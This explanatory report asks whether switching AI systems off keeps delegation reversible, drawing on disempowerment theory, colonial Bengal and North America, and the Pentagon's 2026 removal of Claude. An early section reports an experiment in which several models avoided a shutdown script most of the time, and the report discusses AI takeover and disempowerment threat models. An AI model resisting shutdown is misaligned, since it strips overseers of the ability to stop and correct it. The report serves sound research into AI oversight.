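# Does an off switch keep delegation to AI reversible?

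## The claim that an off switch keeps delegation reversible

Delegation to AI means letting an AI system make decisions that people used to make, or prepare them so fully that people only approve them. A bank delegates when its software approves loans, and also when a loan officer signs every file the software gives her, because her signature no longer affects which loans are approved. Companies, hospitals, armies and government offices now delegate this kind of work, and much of the argument over whether they should depends on whether they could take it back.

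People who doubt that an off switch keeps delegation reversible sometimes compare AI systems to colonial conquerors. Small groups of outsiders with better weapons or better organisation took over functions that much larger societies relied on, as the East India Company did with tax collection in Bengal. By the time local rulers wanted those functions back, they often had no way to take them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) draw a gentler parallel with Indigenous peoples in North America today, whose cultures are in some ways livelier than ever but have little influence over the states around them. They suggest that human culture as a whole could end up in a similar position beside AI.

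The usual reply is that an AI system, unlike a colonial power, can be switched off by its owner. It runs on hardware that somebody owns, in a building that somebody can enter, on electricity that somebody pays for. Colonised peoples faced human agents with their own aims, their own armies and a home country out of reach, and nobody in Bengal could shut down the East India Company.

This reply is stronger than it sounds, because a shutdown, unlike a revolt, is easy to undo. The owner keeps the model's files and can restart it the next morning, so a mere suspicion is enough reason to switch it off. Owners also delegate work piece by piece and can take it back the same way. A lender, for example, could take back decisions on the largest loans first and leave the small ones to the software. A defender of the reply can accept that people will sometimes regret handing work over, as long as she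 believes they will be able to bear the consequences.

Even critics such as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), whose paper *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* is mostly about catastrophe, accept that an off switch is a practical and effective safeguard in many settings. If a model runs on known infrastructure, its operators can disconnect it, revoke its permissions or shut down the hardware.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) starts from the same reply and examines the standard answer to it, that capable AI agents would resist being shut down. He finds this answer insufficiently supported. One argument for it is that staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so almost any agent will try to stay on. Thorstad points out that an agent may have many goals at once, possibly including human welfare, and that a catastrophe would hinder many of them.

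Thorstad also discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that calling up the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply cut that to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When a team at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, the resistance disappeared. Thorstad warns against drawing broad conclusions from a single study of a single task. The same caution applies to the reassuring results, since a maths exercise with models from 2025 can't show that later models will comply when more is at stake.

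Systems that resist shutdown are a separate problem, so from here on this report assumes that the switch works immediately every time. Thorstad describes that problem as designing an agent that shuts down on request, does not try to prevent the request, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. These are all properties of the machine. An engineer could build an agent with all of them, and its owner could still switch it off and find that nobody knows how to do the work.

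### Stopping the system and getting the work back

People who argue that an off switch keeps delegation reversible tend to treat stopping the system, restoring the work, and restoring people's authority over the work as the same thing. The differences are easier to see in an imaginary city housing office where an AI system has ranked applications for six years.

The office can stop the AI system in a minute, but the next morning four hundred applications are waiting, and someone or something has to rank them. *Shutdown* here means only stopping an AI system from running. The *fallback* is whatever takes over the work, such as the office's own staff, the points-based software it used before, or another supplier. The *restoration time* runs from the shutdown until the office can again do the work to an acceptable standard by other means. It might be a day if the old software still runs and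 the staff remember how to use it, or a year if the office has to recruit and train caseworkers.

Suppose the office signs with a competing AI company on Thursday and the queue clears by the weekend. That is *substitution*, the replacement of one AI system with another. The office no longer relies on a particular supplier, but the work is still delegated to AI. Substitution is easy to confuse with ending the delegation when a well-known product is removed, as when the Pentagon removed Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2026.

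Now suppose that the office hires caseworkers instead. People are doing the work again, but they may not have authority over it. Authority means that someone can set the criteria, change them for a reason and answer for the result. If the new staff rank families with a checklist that a consultant extracted from the system's past rankings, and nobody in the office can explain why overcrowding counts for more than damp, they are carrying out the system's policy by hand. People can also lose authority while the system is running. A director may have every legal right to overrule a ranking but no independent basis for doing so. *Reversal* means restoring both the work and the authority over it to people, at a tolerable standard.

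None of this changes the decisions the system has already made. The families it turned down in its third year have moved away, and other people live in the flats. Sienicki and Sienicki make the general point that once people have acted on harmful outputs, or the effects have spread into other systems, stopping the source may prevent further damage but leave the earlier consequences in place. Reopening old files is a separate job that requires records and people who can judge what the right ranking would have been, and the office is short of those people.

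A defender of the off switch could reply that she only claimed it would stop the system. That is fair, but it doesn't answer the colonial comparison, which was about functions that a society handed over and could not get back. We can infer little from the switch about whether a society could take functions back from AI until we know what happens after the system stops.

### From Butler to gradual disempowerment

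The worry that people could become too dependent on machines to stop them is much older than computers. An early version appears in "Darwin Among the Machines", a letter by Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand. It was published in the Christchurch *Press* on 13 June 1863 and reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces*. Butler argued, at least partly in jest, that machines were developing faster than animals or plants and would in time hold supremacy over the earth, so people should declare war on them and destroy every one. He imagined a reader objecting that this was impossible under present conditions, and answered that if so, "the mischief is already done" and people had in effect accepted their servitude.

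Butler thus made the inability to withdraw his test of who is in charge. Another passage in the same letter shows why that test is not quite right. He wrote that if all the animals in Great Britain except man died and foreign trade stopped, the loss of human life would be fearful. That was surely true in 1863, yet the animals did not govern Britain. Depending heavily on something does not by itself put it in authority. Butler's argument still supports the narrower point that a right to withdraw is worth little to people who could not use it without serious harm to themselves.

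Butler later developed these ideas in *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a country whose people have got rid of their more advanced machines. The off switch itself comes up in *Can Digital Computers Think?* (Turing, 1951), a lecture the BBC broadcast on 15 May of that year. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, mentioned turning off the power as a way people might keep machines subordinate.

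Theodore Kaczynski, who killed three people with mail bombs, stated the objection bluntly in the manifesto that American newspapers printed in 1995. Bill Joy (2000), a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, quoted the passage at length in *Wired*. In the scenario Kaczynski described, people voluntarily let machines make more of their decisions because the machines decide better. Eventually the decisions that keep society running become too complex for people to make intelligently, and at that point turning the machines off "would amount to suicide".

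Kaczynski added a mechanism that Butler's letter lacks. In his account, the work becomes too complex for the people who used to do it, so they can no longer take it back. He offered this as one possibility, alongside another in which people keep control. He gave no example or figure to support calling a shutdown "suicide", and the losses could fall anywhere between a bad week and the end of civilisation. The *withdrawal loss* is everything lost by stopping a system: work undone, the expense of rebuilding, and ground lost to rivals who keep theirs.

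Shutting down a system becomes more disruptive with *load-bearing integration*, when other processes depend on the system's output and fail or degrade without it. In the housing office, a shutdown causes modest disruption while only the housing staff use the rankings. It causes much more once the schools department uses the same system's forecasts to plan school places and the council uses them to set its budget.

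Kulveit and colleagues extended the argument from particular machines to whole societies. They use *gradual disempowerment* to mean a loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small advances in AI, without a sudden leap in capability or a plot by AI systems. They think institutions serve people partly because people vote, boycott and choose what to buy, but more importantly because institutions need people. Firms need workers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A state that lives on oil revenue needs its citizens less and can more easily ignore them. They argue that every state could drift towards that position if AI takes over enough of the work.

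Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms that insist on close human oversight would lose out to firms that hand more control to AI, so a firm that took back control alone would be at a disadvantage. They also argue that firms and individuals stop investing in human skills as soon as they expect a machine to take over the task, which they call anticipatory disinvestment. This leads to *deskilling*, the loss of ability in people who have stopped practising a task or who never learned it. If they are right about the timing, restoration time can start to grow before anyone has delegated anything, because the trainees have already gone elsewhere.

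The paper concludes that the loss of influence could become "effectively irreversible", but that people can still intervene now. Its argument is theoretical and, as it acknowledges, hard to check because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could do without human participation. Oil states are suggestive, but they still employ people to run everything besides oil.

The writer who puts the off switch squarely into this picture is GideonF (2025), in *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*, a draft that its author posted for criticism on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. He grants the reply its main premise: the AI systems shut down when asked and do not try to prevent it. He then sketches eight routes by which people could lose influence for good regardless. Some involve power struggles among the people who hold the switches,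 or new legal rights for AI. Three concern dependence and competition:

- Shutdown costs too much. Backups can no longer replicate what the systems do, and people who profit from the systems lobby to keep it that way.
- Organisations that ever use their veto lose to organisations that never do, so the veto survives only on paper.
- Everyone might gain if all switched off together, but each owner does best by letting the others go first and running ahead in the meantime.

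GideonF acknowledges that these scenarios are abstract. The best criticism of them came in the comments, where Davidmanheim objected that "disempowerment" implies losing control that people now have, and that they mostly don't have it. In a liberal democracy today, a majority of citizens who want a company to turn off a particular data centre cannot reliably make that happen. David Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, disputed that AI had played little part in this so far, but agreed that the process may continue older trends.

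The objection seems right, though limited. AI systems have separate owners rather than a collective "we" controlling one switch, and each owner has its own fallback and its own set of people whom a shutdown would harm. The question should therefore be, at least at first, whether each particular owner can reverse its delegation.

Sienicki and Sienicki write that an organisation may keep both legal authority and physical access and still find it increasingly hard to intervene, because it has no workable alternative. They do not think this is inevitable, since independent fallback systems, staff who keep their expertise, and a tested changeover can all make interruption less disruptive. Their concern is whether delegation stays "reversible in practice", even if the organisation keeps a nominal right to withdraw.

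They also list six things that the capacity to intervene depends on: finding the process, observing what it does, having the authority to stop it, being able to isolate it, how much important functions depend on it, and how much independent fallback there is. They write this capacity as a mathematical function of the six but don't specify its form. If the switch works and the owner knows what to switch off, only dependence and fallback remain, and it is easy to write a rough formula for those two.

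### When an owner would use the switch

Consider an owner who suspects that a system will do serious harm if it keeps running. Let *p* be the probability of the harm, *H* its size and *W* the withdrawal cost. A rational owner who weighs expected costs uses the switch only if

*p* × *H* > *W*

or, put differently, only if *p* is greater than *W*/*H*. In the simplest case the withdrawal cost is the loss per day multiplied by the restoration time.

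The longer it takes to restore the work, the more probable the harm must be before the owner should switch the system off. Suppose, for illustration, that the harm would come to $1 billion and that the owner loses $1 million for every day without the work. If restoration takes 10 days, withdrawal costs $10 million, and the owner should switch off as soon as the probability of harm passes 1%. If restoration takes 300 days, withdrawal costs $300 million, and the owner should wait until the probability passes 30%, even though the switch, the system and the danger are the same. At 1,000 days, withdrawal costs as much as the harm, so the owner gains nothing by switching off even when the harm is certain.

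So a switch can work and still be useless to its owner. But by the same calculation, when restoration takes only 10 days, the owner can reasonably turn the system off on a weak suspicion, be wrong, and do it again the next year. "We can always turn it off" is true of such systems, and there may be many of them.

The threshold moves a good deal with small changes to the story:

| Situation | Acts above, if restoration takes 10 days | Acts above, if restoration takes 300 days |
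|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 1% | 30% |
| A fallback does 80% of the work from the first day | 0.2% | 6% |
| Half of the harm has already happened or can no longer be stopped | 2% | 60% |
| The owner would bear only a tenth of the harm | 10% | never |

Even a mediocre fallback helps a lot here if it is ready on the first morning of a shutdown and can handle most of the work. That is a reason to keep the old software running and a few people in practice, even when both look wasteful. The row on harm that has already happened illustrates the point about past decisions with numbers. The later the owner acts, the less harm a shutdown can prevent, while the losses from the shutdown itself stay the same.

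The last row accounts for who bears the losses, which the basic condition leaves out. An owner who would lose the full $1 million a day but suffer only a tenth of the eventual harm, because customers or strangers suffer the rest, has no reason to act on any danger less than 10% likely. With the long restoration time, she has no reason to act at all. Conversely, a government that orders a shutdown does not itself lose the working days, and the people who relied on the system may bear the losses from a shutdown over a danger that was never very likely.

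The condition also assumes that the owner knows *p*, but one engineer may put the danger at 2% and another at 40%. An owner who needs 10 days can ignore the disagreement, since both estimates are above 1%. For an owner who needs 300 days, the decision depends on which engineer is right, and the natural response is to commission another review while the system keeps running. Waiting for better evidence can be sensible, but an owner who had quietly lost the ability to stop the system would also wait, and the two cases are hard to tell apart from outside.

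Restoration time is also uncertain, and it can change. Most owners have never tried a week without the system, so their estimate is a guess, and it becomes outdated if staff leave and skills fade while the system is in use. An owner who could have recovered in 10 days during the first year may need 300 by the fifth. A 5% suspicion that would easily have justified switching off in the first year would then no longer be enough.

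An owner also cannot work out the figure from her own office alone. Under *correlated dependence*, many organisations rely on the same system or supplier, so they lose it together and compete for the same fallback. If two hundred housing offices lose the same system on the same morning, they will all call the same agencies, and an office that could normally hire temporary caseworkers within a fortnight may have to wait longer.

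## Two colonial cases: tax collection in Bengal and trade goods in North America

The off-switch reply assumes that colonised peoples never had anything like a switch. Bengal plainly had none in 1800, but this was much less clear in 1757, when the East India Company was a trading firm with some fortified warehouses and a few thousand soldiers, and the ruler of Bengal had a far larger army and nearly all the tax revenue. If colonised peoples could at some point have ended their dependence, the comparison with AI should be about how they lost that chance.

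### What the emperor granted in 1765

Under the Mughal emperors, two officials governed each province. The *nazim*, or Nawab, commanded the troops and kept order, and the *diwan* collected the taxes. Emperors kept the offices apart so that no governor could both command an army and control the money that paid for it. By the middle of the eighteenth century, the Nawabs of Bengal controlled both offices and did largely as they pleased.

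On 12 August 1765 the emperor Shah Alam II issued a *firman*, an imperial order, making the East India Company his diwan for Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. This gave the Company the right to collect the revenue, which historians call the *diwani* and usually credit to the Treaty of Allahabad. That treaty came four days later and made peace with the neighbouring state of Awadh. eCampusOntario's *Treaty Text* shows that none of its eleven articles grants the diwani. Aitchison and Talbot's *A Collection of Treaties, Engagements, and Sunnuds* reprints the firman and the agreements made around it.

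Under the firman, the Company had to guarantee the emperor 2.6 million rupees a year and cover the expenses of the Nawab's government, and it could keep whatever was left. An agreement a week later made the tribute payable in monthly instalments at Patna. Shah Alam wrote no right of recall into the grant. He ordered his descendants and ministers to leave the office with the Company "for ever and ever" and to treat it as safe from dismissal. But he made the grant conditional on the Company standing surety for the tribute, which gave him or a later emperor a good argument for cancelling it if the payments stopped.

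The bargain was a reasonable one for Shah Alam. He had been unable to return to Delhi, his capital, and *Micro-history Lost in a Global Narrative*, a scholarly article on the grant, points out that he controlled none of the three provinces when he gave their revenue away. Bengal and Bihar had been independent since the 1740s, and the Marathas, then the strongest Indian power, had occupied Orissa. In return for taxes he could not collect, he got a regular income. The treaty also gave him the district of Kora and part of Allahabad, and let Company troops stay in the city to protect him if he wanted them.

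### How the Nawabs ran out of soldiers

The emperor had no army in Bengal, so in practice only the Nawab could have taken the revenue back, and the Nawabs had lost most of their means of doing so before the emperor signed away the right to collect it.

In 1757 Mir Jafar, a general who wanted the throne, made an agreement with the Company. Its army then defeated the reigning Nawab at Plassey and installed Mir Jafar in his place. The agreement's terms appear in *Indian Records*, a collection that a supporter of a later Nawab published in 1870. Mir Jafar promised to pay for English troops whenever he asked for their help. On paper, the Company's army was a service he could hire when he needed it.

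Within two years Mir Jafar was looking for another supplier. According to Aitchison and Talbot, he secretly encouraged the Dutch to send seven armed ships from Batavia, in Java, hoping they would counterbalance the English. Robert Clive, who commanded for the Company, frightened him into signing an order for the ships to leave, then used that order as a pretext for attacking them. The Dutch lost every ship. In the terms used here, Mir Jafar had attempted substitution, and the Company, his existing supplier, had destroyed the substitute.

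In 1760 the Company replaced Mir Jafar with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim, and took the revenue of three districts as part of the deal. Mir Qasim came much closer to a reversal. He reorganised his army and set up workshops to make muskets. When the Company's employees insisted on trading without paying duty, he lifted the duties for every merchant, which removed their advantage. War broke out in 1763. The Company won, restored Mir Jafar, and had him put the duties back. Mir Qasim escaped to Awadh and persuaded its ruler and Shah Alam to fight beside him. The Company beat all three at Buxar in October 1764.

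One Nawab had tried to bring in a rival to the Company, and another, Mir Qasim, had tried to manage by himself. Nobody can say how close Mir Qasim came to succeeding. But the Company twice thought it had to fight to keep its position, which suggests that its position was not secure from the start.

After Buxar the Company quickly tightened its restrictions on the Nawab's army. Mir Jafar died in January 1765 and his son Najm-ud-Daula, aged about eighteen, succeeded him. The Company told the new Nawab that its troops were "more to be depended on" than any he could raise, and cheaper, so he needed only enough men to support his officials and collect taxes. The Company was probably right about the quality of its troops, at least. The treaty that limited his army also obliged him to accept Muhammad Reza Khan, an experienced administrator, as a deputy with the chief management of all affairs. The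 Nawab needed the Company's consent to dismiss Reza Khan and to appoint or remove revenue officials.

All of this happened in February, six months before the emperor's grant. The agreements that followed turned the Nawab from a ruler who paid for the Company's soldiers into a pensioner whom the Company paid:

| Date | Forces the Nawab could keep | His yearly allowance from the revenue |
|---|---|---|
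| July 1763 | 12,000 cavalry and 12,000 infantry; more only with the Company's consent | None; the revenue is his |
| February 1765 | Only what his dignity, his officials and tax collection require | None; he pays the Company 500,000 rupees a month while the war lasts |
| September 1765 | A retinue costing at most 3.61 million rupees | 5.39 million rupees |
| May 1766 | A retinue costing at most 2.41 million rupees | 4.19 million rupees |
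| March 1770 | A retinue, within the allowance | 3.18 million rupees |
| 1772 | A retinue, within the allowance | 1.6 million rupees |

The cut of 1766 reduced the allowance by 1.2 million rupees, all of it from the money for guards and soldiers, while the household budget stayed the same. Reza Khan, whom the Nawab could not dismiss, also controlled the money for those soldiers' pay. *Najam-ud-Daulla*, a page of local history from Murshidabad, the Nawab's capital, adds that the Company's representative at court asked the young Nawab to disband an army that cost him 1.8 million rupees a year. The reduction of 1772 was supposed to last only while a later Nawab was a child, but his descendants were still receiving the same sum in 1876.

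### From Indian deputies to direct rule

For the first seven years, the Company hardly collected the taxes itself. Its deputies, Reza Khan in Bengal and Shitab Rai in Bihar, ran the revenue with the officials and Persian-language records that earlier Nawabs had used. Few of the Company's own people could read those records or knew how much each district could pay. In effect, the Company was paying to maintain the best available replacement for itself. If all its soldiers and clerks had sailed home in 1768, the deputies could have kept collecting the next month and sent the money to somebody else.

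It stopped doing so in 1772. On orders from London, Warren Hastings, the new governor, dismissed and arrested Reza Khan, put Europeans in charge of district revenue and moved the central revenue office from Murshidabad to Calcutta, although the treaty of February 1765 had provided that the government's books would always stay at Murshidabad. By the 1790s Indian clerks still did much of the daily work, but the Company was excluding Indians from nearly all senior posts. Men with Reza Khan's experience were dying, and the next generation of Indian administrators was shut out of the senior posts, so it never learned to run a province.

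The tribute ended at about the same time. Shah Alam left Allahabad in 1771 and returned to Delhi under Maratha protection. Hastings took this as grounds to stop paying him, and in 1773 the Company sold Kora and Allahabad to the ruler of Awadh for 5 million rupees. The emperor now had a very strong case for taking back the diwani, because he had granted it on condition that the Company guarantee the tribute. But he had no army near Bengal, and the tribute had been a large part of his income. Cast in Stone's *1765, The Grant of Diwani*, a University of Exeter page, notes that the Company used the revenue of Bengal to finance its trade and military operations. Each year of tax collection therefore helped pay for the army that anyone ending the arrangement would have to fight.

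Meanwhile the emperor's title survived almost untouched. The Company kept striking rupees in Shah Alam's name, including an issue of 1819, thirteen years after his death. In *Regulation XXXVII* of 1793, it accepted imperial land grants as valid if they were made before 12 August 1765, the day the emperor gave it the diwani, and if the holder had taken possession by then and kept it since.

A century later the Nawab's family tried to enforce the old treaties. According to the Qatar Digital Library's *Abstract of Letters from India 1870*, British officials replied that conquest, "however effected", had ended the Nawab's independence and every treaty between him and his conquerors. *Indian Records* argues the family's side, and its preface compares the Company to a steward who takes over a duke's estate and then treats the duke as his pensioner. Hansard's *Motion for a Select Committee* records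 one speaker in the House of Commons mocking the suggestion that a treaty with Mir Jafar had never been a treaty. Both sides had money at stake, so I would not take either as a neutral guide to the law.

A formal right to take a function back is different from the capacity to do so. In Bengal, taking back tax collection required soldiers, officials, records and money. Shah Alam's legal ground for doing so was arguably strongest in 1773, when the Company broke its side of the bargain, but by then he had almost none of these.

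### The objection from Buxar

A defender of the off switch can fairly object that none of this was delegation. Shah Alam made his grant ten months after losing a battle to the people who received it. *The Bengal Reversion, Another Exceptional Case* quotes the historian Grant Duff, who wrote that when Mir Jafar died the English already had Bengal at their disposal and "the Emperor's person in their power". A hospital that buys diagnostic software is not under that kind of coercion.

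The objection is mostly right about the emperor. He had aims of his own. In an order translated in *Appendix Minutes of Evidence Taken of The Trials of Warren Hastings*, he blamed the war on the ruler of Awadh and expected the Company's army to win him Allahabad. But he was pursuing these aims after a defeat, so his grant is poor evidence of what people do when they are free to refuse.

Mir Jafar had more choice. He made his agreement before Plassey because he wanted the help of the Company's army. Once he owed the Company his throne, he had much less freedom, and his successors had even less. Bengal is therefore weak evidence about why organisations hand work over, but better evidence about what they need to take it back. A Nawab who had freely invited the Company in, then cut his army to a retinue because English troops were cheaper, would have been just as helpless in 1772.

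Conquest let the Company write limits on the Nawab's army into his treaties. A free buyer can refuse such terms and keep its own people, and this difference favours the defender. But the buyer may still let those people go to save money.

### Neolin and the trade in guns

Reliance on European goods in North America began with trade, so the objection from Buxar has less force there. The Delawares, or Lenape, first met Dutch fur traders in the early seventeenth century (Bell 2015). They and their neighbours exchanged furs for muskets, powder, metal tools and cloth because these were useful, and a hunter whose rivals had muskets had another reason to want one. By the 1760s, the Delawares and most other Native nations depended on the trade, according to *The Lenape Origins of an Independent America* (Journal of the American Revolution, 2020).

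In 1761 a Delaware man named Neolin had a vision in which the Master of Life told him that his people were suffering because they had taken up too many of the colonists' ways. According to Teaching American History's *The Master of Life*, they were to give up alcohol and guns, return to the bow, and dress in skins. By the next year Neolin had turned the vision into a programme, which Our American Revolution's *Neolin's Vision* describes as a gradual withdrawal from European trade, with complete separation as the long-term aim.

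James Kenny, a Quaker trader at Pittsburgh, recorded a more exact version in his journal in 1763. He had heard that the Delawares planned to train their boys with the bow and arrow for seven years and then give up all trade with white people. If he heard correctly, the people behind the plan had estimated their own restoration time and thought they would need a new generation of hunters. This is one outsider's report, and many Delawares may never have agreed to the plan.

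Native people had probably lost less skill than the word "dependence" suggests. *The Middle Ground* (1991), Richard White's history of the Great Lakes region, describes a slow and uneven adoption of European goods, with older techniques surviving alongside them for a long time. Attackers shot burning arrows at British forts in 1763, so archery had not disappeared, although setting fire to a roof with an arrow takes less practice than feeding a family with a bow through the winter. *Indians 201 Neolin the Delaware Prophet*, a Daily Kos blog post, quotes an account of Neolin's followers giving up firearms and hunting only with the bow, but it is weak evidence of how many people did so.

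Skill with a bow would not have been enough without deer to hunt. *Prophet Movement*, a museum page, attributes much of the growing reliance on trade goods to overhunting and trapping, which had stripped the land of animals. White's earlier book, *The Roots of Dependency* (1983), describes a similar pattern among the Choctaws, Pawnees and Navajos, who came to rely on outsiders as their own ways of getting food broke down. Neolin's vision explained the shortage of animals in religious terms. In the version that Pontiac, an Ottawa war chief, gave in 1763, the Master of Life says he has called the animals back into the depths of the woods and will return them if the people reform.

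Gregory Dowd's *A Spirited Resistance* (1992) treats movements like Neolin's as attempts to recover sacred power, and it would be a mistake to read his programme as mainly economic. Still, it addressed the right difficulty, because people who wanted to live without the trade needed both the skills and a countryside that could support them. They also faced colonists and rival nations who did not intend to give up their guns for seven years.

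### What happened when the British restricted powder

The British cut the supply before Neolin's followers could withdraw from it. Jeffrey Amherst, the British commander-in-chief, stopped the customary diplomatic gifts and restricted sales of guns and ammunition. According to the Journal of the American Revolution, he thought war less likely if Native nations could not stockpile weapons. Those nations had regarded the gifts partly as payment for letting the British occupy their land, so they saw the British as withholding rent while trying to disarm them. Hunters who could not get powder also found it harder to feed their families or obtain skins to trade. William Johnson and George Croghan, who handled British relations with Native nations, warned Amherst that his policy was dangerous.

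They were right. In May 1763 Pontiac besieged Detroit, and by late June Native forces had captured eight British forts. They fought with guns, using powder they had saved, captured or got from French settlers, which shows that cutting people off from something they depend on does not immediately make them harmless.

Pontiac's use of Neolin's message illustrates the difference between reversal and substitution. In the speech printed as The American Yawp's *Pontiac Calls for War, 1763*, the Master of Life tells the people that before the Europeans came, "You had no need of gun nor powder." A few lines later he allows the French to stay and says that he provides the goods they bring. Pontiac wanted to drive out the British and keep a friendlier supplier. The speech reached us through a French observer at Detroit, who may have made the part about the French more favorable, but it is consistent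 with the months Pontiac spent hoping for French help.

France was no longer available as a substitute. It had ceded its claims east of the Mississippi in February, and in October a French commander wrote to Pontiac that no help was coming. With powder running low and the winter hunt approaching, Pontiac lifted the siege.

The British also made concessions. Amherst went home, and in 1764 Johnson distributed gifts at Niagara and reopened trade with nations that made peace. The government also forbade settlement west of the Appalachians. On BackStory's *Many Nations, Under God*, the historian Adam Jortner describes this as Britain conceding that Neolin's religion had won the war. That seems overstated, because ministers had been planning a boundary before the fighting began, and Jortner himself says that settlers were breaking through it by 1768. The war clearly did restore supplies to the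 nations that made peace, which got their powder and gifts back and went on depending on them.

### What an off switch would have changed

The contrast between AI and colonial rule holds for military force. A firm that sells an AI system with a working off switch has commercial interests and may press for contract terms that discourage customers from keeping an alternative, but it can't use soldiers against them. Its customers therefore don't face the largest single obstacle that Mir Qasim faced.

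An off switch leaves the other obstacles in place, and how serious they are depends on when it is used. Suppose the emperor could have made the Company vanish at will. In 1768, Reza Khan's officials would have carried on, and Bengal would have lost its garrison but very little of its administration. By 1800, the emperor would have had no provincial treasury, no army in Bengal and few Indians with recent experience of running a province. A Maratha army might well have arrived and taken over tax collection before he could appoint anyone.

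In North America, making every British trader disappear in 1763 would have achieved even less. It would have met Neolin's final aim seven years too early, when the boys were untrained and deer were scarce, and the muskets would have been useless once the powder ran out. The Delawares could have stopped buying from the traders at any time without an army, but their difficulty was how to live afterwards.

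## The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026

When the Pentagon's leaders decided in February 2026 to get rid of Claude, they had a much easier job than Mir Qasim, who could not get rid of the East India Company without a war. They could choose their own contractors, had rival suppliers who wanted the work, and were angry enough with Anthropic, Claude's maker, to want it gone. Anthropic took them to court but had no way to keep a competitor out. The removal still took a little over seven months, and the department kept using Claude for nearly all of that time.

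### From the contract to the last day of use

In July 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*), each worth up to $200 million (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). The department therefore had three other suppliers from the start, but Claude was the first model approved to run on classified military networks, and until early 2026 it was the only large language model publicly known to be running there. The other contracts were not much use to analysts whose secure computers could only reach Claude.

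Anthropic would not permit the Pentagon to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, while the department insisted on "all lawful purposes". On 27 February President Trump posted an order, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, telling every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. The same post allowed a six-month phase-out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the same day that he was labelling the company a supply-chain risk, a term the government normally reserves for suppliers that a foreign adversary might use for spying or sabotage. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) quotes him barring military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The formal designation followed in the first week of March.

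Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced a deal to put its own models on classified networks (O'Brien and Toropin, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*, 2026). By 1 May the department had similar agreements with xAI, Google and six other companies. The agreements were signed quickly, but the military was still testing the replacements in June, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). That month, the Commerce Department separately put export controls on two newer Claude models.

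The six-month deadline passed on 27 August with Claude still in use. A week later, a top Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described the administration as "not entirely aligned" on the company. The department was by then working towards a new deadline of 30 September. On Monday 5 October, an official told the BBC, and a spokesperson told MeriTalk, that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". That was 220 days after Trump's order and 39 days after the original deadline.

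Anthropic sued over Hegseth's use of both statutes. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one designation and the wider federal ban, describing the government's record as "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). According to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September, under a statute with a broader definition of risk, and the government was opposing Anthropic's request for a rehearing in November.

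### What depended on Claude

Replacing the model itself takes very little time. A source close to Palantir, the defence contractor that hosted Claude on secure military networks, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that it was "simple to swap out the models". Replacing everything that staff and contractors had built around Claude was slow, and this is the clearest available example of other work coming to depend on an AI system.

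Much of it was in Palantir's Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence and other data. In March, Reuters interviewed Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors for a report that Air Force Times carried. Two of them said that Maven used many prompts (written instructions to a model) and workflows (series of automated tasks in which each step uses the result of the last) built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One source said that Palantir would have to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of its software.

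A new model may need new instructions, even though the instructions are in ordinary English, because people write prompts by trial and error against one particular model. If Claude tends to leave out dates, someone adds a line telling it to include them. If the next step in the workflow needs a list in a certain format, someone adjusts the wording until Claude reliably produces it. Another model may respond differently to the same words, and a small difference at the first step can break the third. One contractor told Reuters that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. Such inconsistency is a nuisance in a chat window, but it can stop an automated process.

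Staff had also made their own agents, programs that used Claude to sift through large amounts of data, and would lose them in the move. Developers were losing Claude Code too. Ordinary software that Claude helped to write will still run after Claude is removed, although its maintainers may miss the help. But an agent that calls Claude every time it runs will stop working on the day of removal.

Some of what depended on Claude was its users' knowledge. Every model makes its own kinds of mistake, and regular users had learned which of Claude's answers needed a second look. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University who studies how people over-rely on machines, told Scientific American that she worried about the early stages of the change, when users might keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. Those who had customised Claude the most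 would be most at risk.

The replacement then needed security approval. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. Another contractor said only "months". Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office on Pentagon systems takes "months and months and months".

In March, after deciding to remove Claude, the department ordered its contractors to assess and report how much they relied on Anthropic's products. An exit plan of the kind some financial regulators require would have recorded this information before the decision.

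Yet by the standards of 2026 the integration was fairly shallow. Kahn described the military's use of Claude as closer to a chatbot than to an agent acting freely, confined to certain parts of the classified network and unable to trigger anything in the physical world. An organisation whose AI agents place orders, move money and give each other tasks would probably have more to rebuild. But it might also install new software faster than the Pentagon, where installing Microsoft Office can take months. Other organisations could therefore need more or less time than the Pentagon's seven months.

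### How much of the delay was reluctance

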